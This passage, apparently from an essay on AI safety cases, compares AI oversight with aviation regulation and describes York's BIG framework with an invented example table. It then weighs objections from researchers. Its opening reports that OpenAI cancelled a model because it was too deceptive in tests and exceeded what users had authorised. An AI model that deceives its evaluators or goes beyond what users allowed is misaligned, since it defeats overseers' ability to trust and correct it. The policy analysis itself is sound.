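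OpenAI cancelled that successor in September because it was too deceptive in tests and exceeded what users had authorised. This is evidence that a company's internal review of its own models is not always a formality. NATS also once approved its own safety cases, but the CAA audited how it did so and can withhold approval if a case is inadequate.

Frontier developers in the US have no equivalent supervision under the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It calls for an external auditor, but according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is voluntary, has no penalties and does not appoint an agency to supervise the companies. A company can also easily withdraw promises it makes to itself. According to thezvi, the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own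 if it could not give enough assurance about risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, September 2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies should have to assess risks before training, and that regulators should be able to block a release, a training run or internal use (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). That would give AI regulators something like the CAA's power, but Congress would first have to pass it.

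### York's BIG argument

Safety engineers at the University of York, where GSN and AMLAS were developed, would begin with how a system will be used. The Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case refers to a specific application and a specific operating environment, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats both as important. It uses "upstream" safety for work on a model's dangerous capabilities, separate from any particular deployment, and "downstream" safety for the safety of a system with a known use.

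BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The case should weigh safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical claims with the social ones, and keep to established safety practice. It has four parts, which the table applies to an assistant that suggests checks to aircraft mechanics, similar to the one EASA is exploring with Lufthansa. The examples are invented:

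| Part of the case | What it has to justify | Example for the mechanics' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The trade-offs between safety and other values | Recording mechanics' questions helps to find errors, but also lets managers watch them |
| System safety | The hazards and the protection around the model | Mechanics compare each suggestion with the maintenance manual |
| Purpose-specific model | The data and performance of components trained for one task | A separate network recognises cracks in photographs |
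| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities, risks and guardrails | Tests of how often the language model invents a torque setting |

AMLAS provides the pattern for the third part, and two other York methods provide the patterns for the first two. The evidence for the fourth part comes from capability tests, independent audits and attempts to break the model's guardrails.

This restores much of what was missing in the comparison with aviation. The mechanics' assistant has a defined use and a known workplace, and an airline could work out how many wrong suggestions it can tolerate. An aviation regulator could refuse to approve the assistant. The assistant would still have a short service history, and the airline would have to consider what would happen when the developer updates the model.

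It does not cover somebody who uses the same model elsewhere to plan an attack. No airline or hospital is responsible for that risk, so the developer still has to make the upstream argument. Habli and colleagues accept that such work is essential, and their fourth part allows for it, but that part cannot supply the environment or the failure rate that the upstream argument lacks.

### Useful now, or too early?

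In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety research community, writes that it is unclear how to apply the method to highly capable AI. Long points out that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks they are responsible for, while one that is too wide makes them answer for things they can't control. They then assume a set of operating conditions and usually consider intended use, not attacks.

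Any of this is hard to do for an AI agent that writes its own tools and passes work to other agents. The tools could count as part of the system or part of its surroundings, which the agent may change while it works. Long regards such questions as unsolved scientific problems, the same ones that researchers study as agent foundations. If that is right, better templates will not help much, because the people filling them in do not yet know what they are describing.

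The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more practical objection. He believes that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. But Leveson's worry about confirmation bias is at least as serious for an AI laboratory as for an air traffic provider, since a laboratory that writes and approves its own safety case may lose billions if it rejects that case.

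The argument that other industries already use safety cases is also weaker than it looks. Habli and colleagues, who are among the method's main supporters, acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, not because of conclusive evidence that they work. Feakins and colleagues add that the argument fails altogether if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, as well as because it passed its final tests. A developer that trains a model first and then looks for dangerous behaviour omits this careful design work.

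The best reason to start anyway is that laboratories are already deciding whether to train and release these models. Those decisions rest on assumptions about what the tests would reveal and how people will use the model, and without a written argument, outsiders have no list of those assumptions to challenge. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for more than three years before leaving, argues that the AI industry has far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear and aviation industries and should learn from their experts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Robinson also wants new science, so he and Long may disagree less than they seem to.

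Long's objection also matters less if a laboratory uses the case to decide when to stop a training run. A reviewer can justify stopping the run by finding one necessary claim that doesn't hold, whereas justifying the run itself requires all of them to hold, including the ones that depend on unsolved science.
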